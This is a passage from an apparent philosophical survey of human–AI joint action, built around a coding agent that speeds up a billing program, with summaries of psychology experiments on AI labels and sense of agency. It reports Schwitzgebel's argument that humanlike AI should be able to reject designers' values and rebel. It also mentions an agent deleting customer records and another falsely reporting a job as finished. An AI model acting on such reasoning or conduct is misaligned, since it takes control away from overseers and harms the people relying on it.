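- It would be wrong to let people think that their robots are persons.

Bryson argues that the trouble with human servants is that they are human, with goals and interests they deserve to pursue. A robot has only the goals people give it. It can be frustrated only if somebody gives it goals it cannot meet, and it can mind frustration only if somebody programs it to. Bryson concludes that builders have a duty to make robots to which owners have no duties. They should mass-produce the bodies and back up the memories continuously, so that nobody hesitates between saving a person and saving a robot from a fire.

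Bryson suggests an alternative for readers who dislike the idea of servants. A robot whose only goals come from its user might count as an extension of the user, in the way that some philosophers think a notebook can be part of its owner's memory. There would then be no collaboration, because there would be only one agent. But this view fits the coding agent badly. It implies that the employee deleted the customer records, much as someone might knock over a vase with an elbow. Even people who blame the employee would say that the agent deleted the records and that the employee should have been more careful.

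Bryson conflates design with ownership, but people own wild horses they have caught and do not own the children they conceive through IVF. An example without machines helps show whether design matters by itself. Alfred Mele gives one, known as the zygote argument, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). A goddess, Diana, lives in a world where the past and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, and she works out that if she assembles a zygote in a particular way inside a woman, Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. She does so and never interferes again. Ernie grows up to have excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks carefully about what to do, decides that a certain action is best and performs it, just as Diana planned.

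The argument goes as follows:

1. Ernie is not free or morally responsible, because of how Diana produced his zygote.
2. In a world like his, nothing about how an ordinary zygote comes to exist makes a relevant difference to the freedom or responsibility of the person it grows into.
3. So nobody in such a world is free or morally responsible.

Mele takes no side on whether free will is compatible with determinism. Those who think it is have to reject one of the premises, but Diana's plan seems a poor reason to reject the second. If lightning had assembled exactly the same zygote by accident, Ernie would have had the same thoughts and done the same thing for the same reasons. It is hard to believe that a goddess's wish thirty years earlier could have made him less free. One can still resent Diana for using Ernie for her own purposes without thinking that her plan reduced his freedom.

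The example gives even less support to someone who wants to exclude designed things from joint action. Suppose Diana created Ernie so that a barn would be painted, and he paints it with a neighbour. Each intends that they paint it, their plans mesh, and both know this. Even if we accept the first premise and conclude that Ernie deserves no credit for the barn, surely he and the neighbour painted it together. Being designed may therefore affect what Ernie deserves without affecting whether he acted jointly with the neighbour.

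An AI laboratory foresees much less about its agent than Diana did about Ernie. She knew what Ernie would do on a particular afternoon, while the laboratory could not have predicted how its agent would reorganise the billing program. In that sense, Ernie is more thoroughly designed than the agent. But Diana leaves Ernie alone once she has made him, whereas the laboratory can retrain its agent next week and the employee can give it a different goal in the next message. If anything about the agent's origins threatens its standing as a partner, it is probably this continuing control. A designer may lack such control, as Diana does, and a cult leader could have it over a follower whom nobody designed.

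### Servants built to be willing

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, think that an agent's history matters, though not because somebody designed it. They imagine a conscious spacecraft, Sun Probe, whose first act on waking is to plunge joyfully into the Sun on a scientific mission, because its makers installed that desire. Second Probe starts with childish values, goes to robot school, slowly matures and chooses to become a solar scientist. By the end it may be identical to Sun Probe except in its memories, and it plunges into the Sun for the same reasons. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that Second Probe owns its choice more fully, because it had time to weigh other ways of living.

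Ernie does well by this test because he had a childhood in which to form his values, even though Diana foresaw how it would turn out. A coding agent has a history too, since training takes time, but its developers steer the training towards values they have already picked, which makes the agent more like Sun Probe. Yet the difference between the probes concerns autonomy and responsibility. If each probe had a human crew on Earth who adjusted their plans to its findings while it adjusted its plans to theirs, the two crews would be doing exactly the same thing, so it would be odd to say that only one was working with its probe.

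Their butler robot, Robo-Jeeves, is a more difficult case. He endorses whatever political views his owner, Wooster, holds and would burn off his own legs to make Wooster smile. If Wooster prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Robo-Jeeves must share these irrational, circular preferences. If Wooster dies, all of Robo-Jeeves's desires need reorganising, whereas Wooster would only grieve if he lost Robo-Jeeves. The dependence runs only one way, unlike that between Bratman's partners, whose intentions depend on each other.

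Such a servant could still be a partner in cooking dinner. He would know how much salt to use and would have the sauce ready when Wooster arrived, as a cook does under a head chef. But he and Wooster could not decide together whether to have dinner at all, because deciding together requires each to bring a view that might prevail, and Robo-Jeeves's view is whatever Wooster's turns out to be. This is perhaps the best case for the heteronomy argument. An agent that takes all its ends from someone else cannot help that person choose them, although the two may be able to carry them out together. The employee and the coding agent might speed up the billing program together without having decided together that it was worth doing.

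Schwitzgebel and Garza also object to Robo-Jeeves on moral grounds. If he has the capacities that give human beings their moral status, his makers have built someone who ought to see himself as Wooster's equal but cannot. They propose that designers give any such AI an appropriate appreciation of its own value and the opportunity to explore values other than those the designers installed. They are replying to the philosopher Steve Petersen, who agrees that people could build artificial persons but denies that giving them menial work would amount to a new slavery. They report him as arguing that creating willing servants is not wrong if the servants enjoy the work and would still want it after careful reflection.

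In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons*, a 2025 draft, Schwitzgebel explains how this differs from ordinary employment. He describes a man who has cleaned up in a university canteen since the 1980s. The man obeys his employer's reasonable requests, but he took the job because it suits him, spends his evenings reading and his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert, and would leave if conditions got bad. He serves his employer's ends without ranking his own below them. Schwitzgebel would not object to a robot that lived like this. He insists that AI systems with humanlike capacities should see themselves as equal partners with humans.

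Such a robot would be neither safe nor aligned in his sense of these terms. People could not rely on it never to act against human interests, and its goals would not always match theirs. It would keep its turn on the motorcycle path even if a human wanted it. He argues that systems with humanlike moral standing should not be safe and aligned, because they should be able to reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression, which safe and aligned systems cannot do. He allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as when humanity's survival is at stake. The July break-in shows how harmful it can be when agents depart from the ends they were given, though we need not think those agents were standing up for themselves.

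This brings Schwitzgebel closer to Bryson than their titles suggest. He says that people can have safe and aligned machines if they build them without humanlike moral standing, and Bryson tells builders to build only machines of that kind. They differ over how designing a machine affects what people owe it. Bryson holds that people owe robots nothing because people design and own them. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if an AI had the same morally relevant features as a human, having created it would probably add to people's duties to it, as having a child adds to a parent's duties.

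They also differ over how much builders can know. Bryson writes as if a builder could leave out whatever would create a duty. Schwitzgebel thinks that twenty years will not be enough to settle what gives a being moral standing or how to tell whether a machine has it. He therefore says that designers should not make an AI safe and aligned unless they *know* that it lacks humanlike standing. Taken literally, this would already forbid a laboratory from training an obedient coding agent if it could not rule out that the agent was a person. Bryson could reply that the rule gives far too much weight to a remote possibility, but that reply requires some confidence about what the agent is, and knowing that people designed it is not enough to justify that confidence.

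## Weaker forms of joint action

A two-year-old helps her father lay the table. She carries the spoons, he straightens them, and when he stops to answer the phone she waits for him. They seem to be laying the table together. But Bratman's conditions require each of them to think about what the other intends and knows, and young children are bad at this. In a standard experiment, a child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave the room, then sees another person move the toy to a second box. When asked where the first person will look for the toy, young children usually point to the second box.

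Bratman says only that his conditions are enough for joint action, so he does not have to exclude the girl. But his account doesn't explain what she and her father are doing, or what a shepherd and a sheepdog are doing. Several philosophers have looked for less demanding conditions, at first to cover children and animals, and some now apply these conditions to machines.

Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, argue that two popular views set the requirements for joint action too high. One is Searle's view that only living things have real intentions. The other is Donald Davidson's view that nobody can have an intention without a whole network of beliefs. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, for example, a person must know what pouring is and believe that coffee is a liquid. Davidson concluded that there is a "dramatic" divide between creatures with such a network and creatures with no beliefs.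 Strasser and Wilby object that infants and animals take part in joint actions without such a network. They also think the divide would require a sudden leap in evolution and in each childhood, whereas the evidence suggests gradual learning.

These objections support the case for toddlers as partners in joint action more than the case for machines. Strasser and Wilby point out that critics doubt whether toddlers understand other minds well enough, but doubt whether machines have minds at all. Showing that joint action requires fewer concepts does not strengthen the case for a machine that already has those concepts. A coding agent can explain at length why coffee pours, so by Davidson's standard it is arguably better placed than the two-year-old. If it cannot act jointly with people, the reason is more likely that it lacks something the girl has, such as her desire for her father to come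 back to the table.

### Alphonso and his descendants

Butterfill and Pacherie (2020), in *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, try to find out how much people could do together if they had very simple minds. They use a method called creature construction, in which a philosopher acts as a designer and invents a series of creatures. Each creature can survive on its own and has the abilities of its predecessors plus a new one. The series is not meant to describe how real animals evolved or how children develop.

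The first creature, Alphonso, can tell what goal another's action has but doesn't know that others have intentions or knowledge. He finds one of his kin pushing a boulder that blocks their path, and joins in. Gradually they fall into a rhythm and rock the boulder until it gives way. Butterfill and Pacherie call this a joint action in a minimal sense, because the two agents' actions together make up one event with a common effect. It also has a joint goal, an outcome to which the actions are directed collectively and not just individually. Here the shared rhythm directs the actions collectively. Neither creature needs to know that they share a goal.

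Harder tasks need more than rhythm. If there is fruit on two trees and picking it takes two, Alphonso starts on one tree as if help were coming, and gives up if it doesn't come. That would be too dangerous with a wild pig. People would attack the pig only if they had common knowledge that everyone would join in, but Alphonso cannot think about knowledge, so he relies on two substitutes:

- **Salience:** he attacks if the pig is so loud or smelly that everyone nearby must have noticed it, and nothing else stands out as much.
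- **Triangulation:** he attacks if he can see that his companion has a line of sight both to him and to the pig, or is reacting to them.

His descendants split into two groups. Beki's group learns to point and call, which helps when there are two equally noticeable pigs. At first the calls are only cries of frustration, but Beki's kin notice their effect and begin to call on purpose. They treat one another as "social tools", things whose behaviour they can influence, but not yet as partners. Bemi's group lives where food is scarce and learns to hide berries from stronger rivals. The children of both groups, the Kimi, combine the two skills. They give false danger calls to scare off competitors while silently signalling to their own kin that there is food.

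The substitutes for common knowledge remove one difficulty in the billing example. It seemed odd to say that the employee and the coding agent have common knowledge when experts dispute whether the agent knows anything. But a plan that both can consult may serve the same purpose as a loud pig, and each can rely on it without having any view about the other's mind.

This approach counts too many activities as joint action. Two shoppers who separately empty a shelf meet the minimal definition because they produce a common effect, although they have no joint goal. Bratman's Stranger on Fifth Avenue may even have a joint goal with the two friends, since all three adjust their steps to avoid colliding. Butterfill and Pacherie say their creatures' activities would at least look very much like joint actions, but leave open whether they strictly are.

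### Partners who meet different conditions

In *From tools to social agents*, Anna Strasser argues that if different kinds of agent can have social abilities in different ways, two partners need not have the same abilities. In such an asymmetric joint action, each partner meets its own conditions. A father and a toddler can act together in this way, and Strasser thinks a person and a machine could too.

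Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs*, a talk about large language models, sets out the conditions. The machine needs minimal agency, which on this view requires neither a living body nor Davidson's network of beliefs. The partners also need minimal coordination, which has three parts:

1. They can anticipate each other's next move. Quick, automatic and unspoken processes are enough for this.
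2. There is a minimal sense of commitment, which may be no more than an expectation about what the other will do or a motivation to do one's part.
3. They exchange social information or share a model of the world.

The coding agent does well on the first and third conditions. It can often tell what the employee will want to check, and their messages show each of them what the other is doing. On the second condition, Strasser allows that only one party may have the sense of commitment, and that in the most minimal case this is the human. But then the agent doesn't have to do anything to meet the condition, because an employee who counts on it to finish has already met the condition for both of them.

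For Strasser and Wilby, the asymmetry is that machines may be so expert in means that people can defer to them completely, but have nothing to contribute about ends. They recommend an "AI-stance", in which people treat a machine as fully rational about means and not rational at all about ends. They thought that judging ends would require a general intelligence that was unlikely to arrive soon. This description fits a coding agent of 2026 less well. The employee still decides which ends to pursue, but the agent can contribute to that decision by pointing out that the billing program isn't worth speeding up if the company is about to replace it.

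Strasser prefers a scale to a third category between tools and partners, because a third category would create two new boundaries to argue about. Her scale runs from tool use through interactions with machines, animals and infants to interactions between adults. But a single scale doesn't fit these cases. The agent is far better than an infant or a dog at fitting its plans to someone else's, but far worse at caring whether the other person is there. Which of them is closer to an adult depends on which ability we count as more important.

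### Quasi-social interaction

In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) ask whether someone chatting with a language model is acting jointly with a collaborator. They think interactions with current or future AI may be neither mere tool use nor properly social, and that future models might be junior participants in asymmetric joint actions. In a talk, Strasser calls an interaction quasi-social if it draws on the person's social skills in a way that is not entirely fictional or pointless, and if the machine has features that make social reactions to it appropriate in more than a metaphorical sense.

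The last requirement matters most, and it is easiest to apply to one reaction at a time. Suppose the employee writes, "You forgot the refunds." Between people, this makes sense because the listener can understand the complaint and correct the mistake. The coding agent can do both, whereas a spreadsheet can do neither. But if the employee writes, "You must be tired after all that," nothing in the agent obviously makes sympathy appropriate. The same conversation can therefore be social in some respects and only look social in others.

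At the 2025 congress of SOPHA, a French-speaking society for analytic philosophy, Francesco Franda and Gloria Sansò objected to calling chatbots and automated trading systems "quasi-social". In *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents* (2025), they accept that the term suits young children and animals, who lack advanced cognitive abilities but have emotions that help them connect genuinely with others. Chatbots and trading systems have no emotions, so Franda and Sansò propose to call them non-social agents, which act with a purpose but cannot enter into genuine social relations.

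How serious this objection is depends on the activity. It is a strong objection to calling a chatbot a friend, because a friend would be sorry to lose you. It is weaker for work, because two surgeons who feel nothing for each other can still operate together, and the patient needs each to respond to what the other does. Franda and Sansò could answer that the surgeons have the capacity for emotion even when they don't use it, but it is unclear why an unused capacity should make the operation joint. Like Strasser and Schwitzgebel, they place the machines between tools and partners, but they call them non-social agents, so the dispute is about whether this middle category should be called "social".

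### Four kinds of interaction

A classification that appeared in 2023 divides the territory more finely. It starts from two questions:

1. Does the machine share a goal with the human?
2. Have humans fully described and anticipated the goals and tasks?

| Form of interaction | Shared goal? | Fully anticipated? | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Fully or partly | Trivial |
| Collaboration | Yes, set by the human | Yes | Weak |
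| Cooperation | Yes, set by the human | No | Weak |
| Social partnership | Does not decide | Does not decide | Strong |

A virus scanner that pauses when the user needs the computer's memory coordinates with the user, since each has its own goal but takes account of the other. An imaginary rover on an unknown planet is an example of cooperation. The rover runs on solar power but keeps taking winding routes through the shade. When the scientists on Earth try to steer it into the sun, it warns them against this. Months later, they discover previously unknown energy fields that make the shaded routes more energy-efficient. Nobody had foreseen the rover's solution, and the scientists would not have made this discovery about the planet without it, but only they understand what the discovery means.

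Social partnership depends on what the parties are, so feeling that a machine is a partner does not make it one. Each party must be something the other can treat as an end in itself and not only as a means, which on this view probably requires consciousness.

A hammer does not belong in the table, because it controls nothing and is not an agent. Where a factory robot belongs depends on what it does. If it welds the same seam behind a fence all day, it is an agent in a minimal sense but hardly interacts with anyone. If it slows down when a worker walks past, it coordinates. If it holds a door panel while the worker fastens it, and engineers have programmed every movement, it collaborates. If it has learned from experience to hold the panel in a way that nobody foresaw, it cooperates. The coding agent also cooperates, since it shares the employee's goal of a faster program and reached it in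 a way that none of the company's engineers had thought of.

The first question is useful, but "sharing a goal" means very little here. Köhler's passenger and car share the goal of reaching an address but have no shared intention. The second question is about how much people foresaw, which has little to do with how closely two parties work together. A couple who have cooked together for forty years can predict each other's moves, and they are no less partners than two strangers who surprise each other. The answer also depends on who is predicting, since a robot may be fully predictable to the engineer who programmed it but not to the worker beside it.

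### Commitments with robots

The classification is inconsistent about joint commitments. It first denies that people and machines in the two weak forms have them, and later says that collaboration needs them. The philosophers John Michael and Alessandro Salice draw a distinction that may explain why both statements are tempting.

*The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Michael and Salice, 2016) distinguishes commitment in the strict sense from a sense of commitment. Susie has a strict commitment if she has promised Jennifer that she will collect the children from school and Jennifer has acknowledged the promise. A sense of commitment can arise without a promise. For example, Polly and Pam, who work in the same factory, smoke together on the balcony every afternoon until one day Polly doesn't come. Polly may feel that she owes Pam an explanation, and may feel this more strongly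 if they have smoked together for years, if Pam relies on Polly's lighter, or if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to reach the balcony.

A sense of commitment can arise when one agent wants something that depends on a second agent's contribution. The first agent has a sense that the second is committed if it expects the contribution because what it wants depends on it. The second has a sense of being committed if it is motivated by the belief that the first expects its contribution. With a person and a robot, this gives four possibilities. The person may feel committed to the robot or have a sense that the robot is committed, and the robot may have states that play either role towards the person.

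Many people will object that robots can't commit. Keeping a commitment means resisting a more tempting option, but a robot always does whatever its program ranks highest. If its designers programmed it to rank keeping its commitments highest, it seems to keep them because of the program and not because it made them. Michael and Salice avoid this objection by leaving open whether robots can really commit themselves and aiming only for robots that people treat as if they could.

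The objection may be weaker than they allow. Parents also train their children to keep promises, but nobody says that a grown child who turns down a better invitation because of a promise is only following the training. The relevant question is whether having promised works as a reason, including in situations the training did not cover. A coding agent that has agreed not to touch live data, and refuses a shortcut because of that agreement, behaves as if it does work as a reason. However reliable this behaviour is, it doesn't establish whether the agent *owes* the employee anything.

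Salice and Michael (2017), in *Joint Commitments and Group Identification in Human-Robot Interaction*, discuss commitments that several agents hold together towards a shared goal. These involve a group, so people would have to identify with a group that includes the robot, and Salice and Michael examine the obstacles to this. As with Bratman's conditions, the difficulty is partly on the human side, since an employee may think of the machine only as something to use.

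They advise copying what produces a sense of commitment between people, such as eye contact, a reputation for reliability and closely coordinated work. Vignolo, Sciutti and colleagues tested coordination in *Spatiotemporal Coordination Supports a Sense of Commitment in Human-Robot Interaction*. Manipulating coordination had no main effect, but participants who perceived more coordination felt more committed.

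### A middle category or a new name for tools?

An example from Michael and Salice is a problem for anyone who defines joint action by how the human feels. Frank is relying on his phone for the address of a party, and when the battery runs out, he gets angry as though the phone had betrayed him. He has the one-sided sense of commitment that Strasser accepts as a minimum, but he was using a tool. If the middle category is real, its other conditions must exclude the phone. They do, because the phone doesn't anticipate what Frank will do next or find out what he wants, and it cannot adjust its plans to his.

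*Social robots as depictions of social agents* offers a rival explanation that needs no middle category. It tries to explain why people talk to robots as if to people or animals while knowing that they are machines. When a robot stops moving, for example, they have to decide whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died. The paper proposes that people treat the robot as a depiction of an agent, not as an agent. This is plausible for a robot pet, but it leaves out most of what a coding agent does, because the agent actually speeds up the program, whereas an actor playing a surgeon doesn't actually remove an appendix.

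The philosopher Raul Hakli comes closer to saying that the weaker forms are just tool use. In *Social interaction with robots*, he argues that robots lack the kind of autonomy that matters for being held responsible. He concludes in the abstract, printed in the programme of *The 12th biennal collective intentionality conference* (2020), that strictly speaking robots cannot have commitments or obligations and cannot take part in joint actions. People can still take a "social stance" and treat them as partners for instrumental purposes, because designers can make robots behave exactly as a cooperative partner would.

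But the two-year-old isn't fit to be held responsible either, so Hakli needs another way to distinguish her from the robot. Emotion and consciousness are the obvious candidates, but neither is the same as responsibility.

The middle category also seems to matter in practice. When a coding agent fails, the employee often has to find out how it interpreted the request, and can do so by asking it, whereas the owner of a faulty hammer looks for a crack in the handle. People get better results from such a machine when they explain their purpose, say what they will do themselves and correct misunderstandings, which are skills they learned from working with other people. The word "tool" doesn't convey this, but the machine may still be one. The 2023 classification says that even machines in the cooperation row remain tools that serve human purposes, and like the shepherd's dog, such a machine might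 be both an instrument and a weak partner.

### Obligation, trust and the right to complain

Full joint action also involves obligations between partners, and much less of this remains when one partner is an artefact. Michael and Salice describe a robot museum guide, Rackham, that behaved like a partner although no such obligations held between it and the visitors. Rackham made explicit agreements with visitors to guide them through an exhibition, checked whether they were following, waited for them and adjusted its speed to theirs. Gilbert's two walkers owe each other this kind of behaviour. But a visitor who leaves halfway through has not wronged Rackham, and if Rackham leaves the visitor behind, the museum owes the visitor an apology.

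When a person acts with a toddler or a dog, obligation runs in at least one direction. A father who has promised his daughter a game after supper owes her the game, though she may owe him nothing for wandering off with the spoons. Michael and Salice imagine Sam picking up a ball while he tidies the living room. His dog Woofer bounds over to play, and Sam feels obliged to throw it. They use this as a case of feeling committed without believing that one is, but Sam may also have a small real obligation, because Woofer will be disappointed if he doesn't throw the ball. With a machine that cannot be disappointed or harmed, there seems to be no obligation in either direction.

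People can partly trust the artefacts they work with. The 2023 classification reserves the word "trust" for conscious partners, whose good will a person can count on, and recommends speaking of a machine's "reliability", which people can measure. That term suits a welding robot better than the coding agent, because the employee relies on what the agent will do in situations nobody has tested, such as whether it will ask before deleting something it doesn't recognise. This is like relying on a colleague's judgment. But if the agent gets it wrong, the employee can be disappointed in it without having been betrayed, because it never had any good will towards them.

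The right to complain when a partner quits divides in a similar way. Suppose the agent stops halfway and reports that the job is finished. The employee can tell it that it isn't, and this will often work, since the agent can understand the complaint and carry on. Complaining to the agent therefore makes sense as a way to get the job done. But if the employee is demanding something they have a right to, they have to complain to the laboratory that sold the agent or the employer who supplied it.

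## Whether people experience machines as partners

Frank felt betrayed when his phone's battery ran out, even though the phone owed him nothing. People can feel let down by a machine, or in good company with one, whether or not it is a partner. These feelings still matter to the debate because Evans, Robbins and Bryson worry about how the word "collaboration" affects people who hear it, which experiments can help determine.

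### The sense of agency

Someone who flips a switch and sees a lamp come on normally feels that they turned it on. Psychologists call this experience of controlling one's actions and their effects the sense of agency. The direct way to measure it is to ask people how much control they felt, but they may report what they think must be true. For example, if they know that a computer was steering, they may say they had little control regardless of how much they felt.

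The best-known indirect measure is intentional binding. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People who press the key on purpose tend to underestimate it. Researchers have long treated this underestimate as a sign that a person feels in control, even without having thought about it.

Recent work has made this less certain. In a 2019 experiment by Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues, people sat still and watched a virtual copy of their arm press the key, and the delay seemed shorter then too. They had not acted, so their intentions cannot explain the effect. Binding may show only that people take one event to have caused the other.

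### From "I did it" to "we did it"

Musicians, dancers and soldiers at drill sometimes describe losing themselves in the group. In *Sense of agency in joint action*, Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish two claims about the sense of agency in such cases. The milder claim is that a violinist in a quartet feels "I am playing" and "we are playing" at the same time. The stronger claim is that the players feel they are one and no longer have separate senses of agency, a state psychologists call "we-agency". If it exists, it could matter for responsibility, because people rely on their sense of agency to tell their own actions from other people's.

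Much of the evidence comes from studies of binding. In a 2011 experiment, pairs of people pressed a space bar together and then heard a tone. They gave similar estimates of the delay whether they thought they or their partner had pressed first, which suggests that people feel some agency over what a partner does. Le Besnerais and colleagues accept this but point out that it doesn't support the stronger claim, because someone with one sense of agency for themselves and another for their partner would give the same estimates.

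A better test is whether the feeling of "I did it" fades while the feeling of "we did it" remains. In one study, pairs of people made the same movements at the same time, which should blur the line between them. They felt that they influenced each other, but their ratings of their own agency did not fall. Le Besnerais and colleagues also reinterpret a study of a music quartet. The researchers who conducted it took the players' descriptions as evidence of a shift to we-agency, but they also wrote that the musicians experience the music as having a "will" to which they must submit. That sounds more like losing the sense of agency altogether than sharing it. Le Besnerais and colleagues recommend that psychologists abandon the idea of we-agency until there is evidence for it.

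They propose instead that partners keep a sense of their own agency and also have a sense of the other's, and that the two depend on each other. Their main support comes from experiments that replaced the human partner with a computer or a robot. Binding disappeared for both the partner's contribution and the participant's own. The loss of binding for the participant's own contribution is surprising, since a person working with a machine might be expected to feel more in charge. But the proposal relies heavily on binding, a measure that is now in doubt. The case against we-agency is stronger, because people's direct ratings also support it.

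It also fits Bratman's account, in which each partner keeps their own intention. Gilbert defines her "plural subject" by a commitment rather than a feeling of we-agency, so José is committed to walking to the bank with Marta even if he feels separate from her.

### Sharing a cursor with a person or a computer

Woolford and Suzuki (2026) compared human and computer partners directly in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*. They recruited 46 students at Hokkaido University in Japan and seated them in pairs, with a screen between partners. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor towards one of two virtual buttons. Pressing a button set off a tone after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds, and the student then estimated the delay.

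The students worked under three conditions, and always knew which one they were in:

- **Alone:** the cursor followed the student's own hand.
- **With a person:** the cursor stayed midway between the partners' two hands, and the motors pulled each hand towards it. To press a button, both had to move the same way.
- **With a computer:** the program picked a button at random at the start of each trial and never switched. It pulled the student's hand through the press, leaving the student only slight control over the path.

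Each student completed 180 trials. At the end, they rated how much they had felt that they were pressing the button intentionally, on a scale from −3 to +3. Woolford and Suzuki left five students out of the binding analysis because those students' estimates hardly tracked the real delays.

| Condition | Average agency rating | Estimate of 300 ms | Estimate of 500 ms | Estimate of 700 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
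| Alone | 2.57 | 314 | 489 | 682 |
| With a person | 0.24 | 387 | 507 | 661 |
| With a computer | −2.24 | 341 | 491 | 632 |

As expected, students reported in their ratings that they felt in control when they were alone and felt almost no control with the computer. If binding measured the same feeling, their estimates should have been shortest alone and longest with the computer. But across the three delays, the estimates averaged about 495 milliseconds alone, 518 with a person and 488 with the computer, and these differences were not statistically significant. The estimates did become less precise with either kind of partner. Students overestimated the short delay and underestimated the long one, probably because they were less sure exactly when the button had gone down.

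The average for human pairs hid a difference between two groups of students. Of the 41 in the analysis, 22 said they had pressed the button intentionally when working with another person, and 19 said they had not. Relative to their own estimates when alone, the first group showed stronger binding than the second, by 0.82 standard deviations. Their hand movements help explain this difference. In 17 of 22 pairs, one partner led more consistently than would be likely by chance. Leaders tended to report more agency than followers and showed stronger binding.

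Woolford and Suzuki could not find such a pattern with the computer, because the computer always led. All but two of the students gave negative ratings, so there were no human leaders to compare with the followers. Yet binding was about as strong as when students worked alone. Woolford and Suzuki's explanation is that the computer moved smoothly and regularly, so students could predict when the press would come even though they had little control over it.

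The low ratings may therefore have more to do with this computer never giving way than with its being a machine. A human partner who chose a button every time and dragged the other's hand to it would probably get low ratings too. An experiment to separate the two explanations would need a computer that sometimes gives way and a person who never does. A 2019 experiment by Ouriel Grynszpan and colleagues came closer, with a robotic partner that could lead or yield. Binding was stronger with a human than with the robot, even though participants believed the robot's movements were a person's. Woolford and Suzuki suggest that a partner that sometimes yields is also harder to predict, which could explain the weaker binding.

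Their question about pressing the button intentionally also concerned "I", not "we". A follower might truthfully say "I wasn't really pressing it" and still feel that the pair had pressed it together. And binding works only over very short delays, so researchers cannot use it to learn how the employee feels when they come back in the morning and find the billing program finished.

### Three AI writing editors

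Writing with an AI system is closer to the billing example. For *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built three versions of a text editor in which a language model suggested changes and left comments. The first, most machinelike version waited until the writer asked for feedback. The second made suggestions while the writer typed, and they appeared all at once. The third also worked while the writer typed, but it had its own cursor, which moved around the text as if reading, then went to the right place and typed each suggestion letter by letter.

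The researchers asked 48 people to write a short opinion piece about smartphones, with 16 using each version. They then let everyone try the other two versions on shorter tasks and interviewed them. After the main task, participants filled in a questionnaire about how competent, humanlike and flexible the editor was as a partner in communication. The average scores were 76.3 for the first version, 64.7 for the second and 77.4 for the third. The drop from the first to the second was statistically significant, while the rise from the second to the third was borderline. The groups were so small that the exact figures don't mean much.

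The interviews make the drop more puzzling, because participants said an editor that worked alongside them felt more human and collaborative than one that waited. Yin and colleagues suggest that the more active editor led people to expect humanlike communication and then failed to provide it. People may also have found it annoying, since several complained that it interrupted them, and one complained that it suggested things they were about to write anyway.

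The cursor made it feel more as though someone else was there. One participant said it was like "writing with someone else" in Google Docs, and others felt watched or hurried. Some stopped mid-sentence to see what the editor would do next. Much of this impression was misleading, because the language model received the text in the same form in all three versions and the wandering cursor only made it look as though something was reading along. But the cursor also showed where the next suggestion would appear, so people could keep writing elsewhere. Strasser counts being able to anticipate a partner's next move as part of minimal coordination, and to that extent the cursor made the editor easier to work with.

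Even so, participants generally said they wanted to use the editor as a tool and that a tool does not need to seem human. One found the editor easier to ignore than a person because there was "nobody else's emotion to consider". This participant had noticed one of the differences philosophers point to, that a writer does not wrong the editor by ignoring it.

### What the label does

Researchers can also keep the machine the same and change only how they describe it. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which people planned a trip from Montreal with help from what they were told was a chatbot. The researchers told different groups that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, and gave a fifth group no description.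 Trained customer-support workers actually typed the replies, without knowing which description the participant had read.

People liked the bot better when its description made it sound less skilled. On a five-point scale, their willingness to go on using it averaged 4.25 when they expected a toddler or a teenager and 3.42 when they expected an executive or a professional, and their desire to cooperate with it averaged 4.39 and 3.69 respectively. Khadpe and colleagues think that people compared the bot with what they had expected, so they were impressed when a "toddler" could book flights and disappointed when a "professional" lacked some information. But 80 other people, who read a description without using the bot, were more eager to try it when it sounded more skilled. A company that makes its bot sound highly skilled may therefore attract more customers but lose them once they use it.

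These participants all had a human partner who was trying to help them, and the analysis excluded the few who suspected this. A one-sentence description changed how much they wanted to cooperate with that partner, but the researchers found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used in conversation.

More recent experiments compare the two words at issue in the philosophical debate, "tool" and "teammate". In *What's in a Name?* (2026), 505 students imagined that an AI system was joining their team. Students who were told it was a "teammate" credited it with more agency, such as the ability to plan and set goals, and more conscious experience than those told it was a "tool". Students who saw more agency in the system also expected it to be more useful and easier to deal with. But after controlling for these beliefs about its mind, the word "teammate" made students rate the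 system as *less* useful and made them less keen to interact with it, perhaps because some found the word presumptuous. The two effects partly cancelled out, so calling software a teammate may not make it more popular.

The word also has a limited effect on what people believe. In an earlier experiment in the same work, students rated the conscious experience of a new AI "teammate" at 2.73 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.91 for human newcomers. They rated the AI's agency much closer to a human's. These ratings roughly match the view of the philosophers who grant that machines pursue goals but doubt that they feel anything.

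Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, in *Working With AI*, also asked people to imagine a workplace. They assigned 217 participants to work with an AI system described as a teammate or as a tool, and found that those who perceived it as a teammate felt more cohesion in the team. But this finding concerns how participants perceived the system, and an employer can choose only how to describe it. People who already enjoy working with their team may also be more inclined to see the machine as part of it.

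Imagining a colleague is also easier than working with one. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave real work to managers in human resources and finance, and analysed results from 813. The managers had 20 minutes to check up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. The documents were always the same, but managers read that they came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 whom they supervised, or a human employee called Alex.

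The label made no detectable difference across the whole sample, but it did among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. In a preliminary survey, 23 percent of managers had said their companies did this. Among managers at such companies, calling the source an AI employee instead of an AI tool lowered accuracy by about 16 percent, on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. Requests for another round of review rose by 44 percent, from half of the managers to nearly three quarters. The AI employee label also made managers feel less accountable for the documents. The human "Alex" label did not have the same effects, so the managers were not simply treating the AI like another junior colleague.

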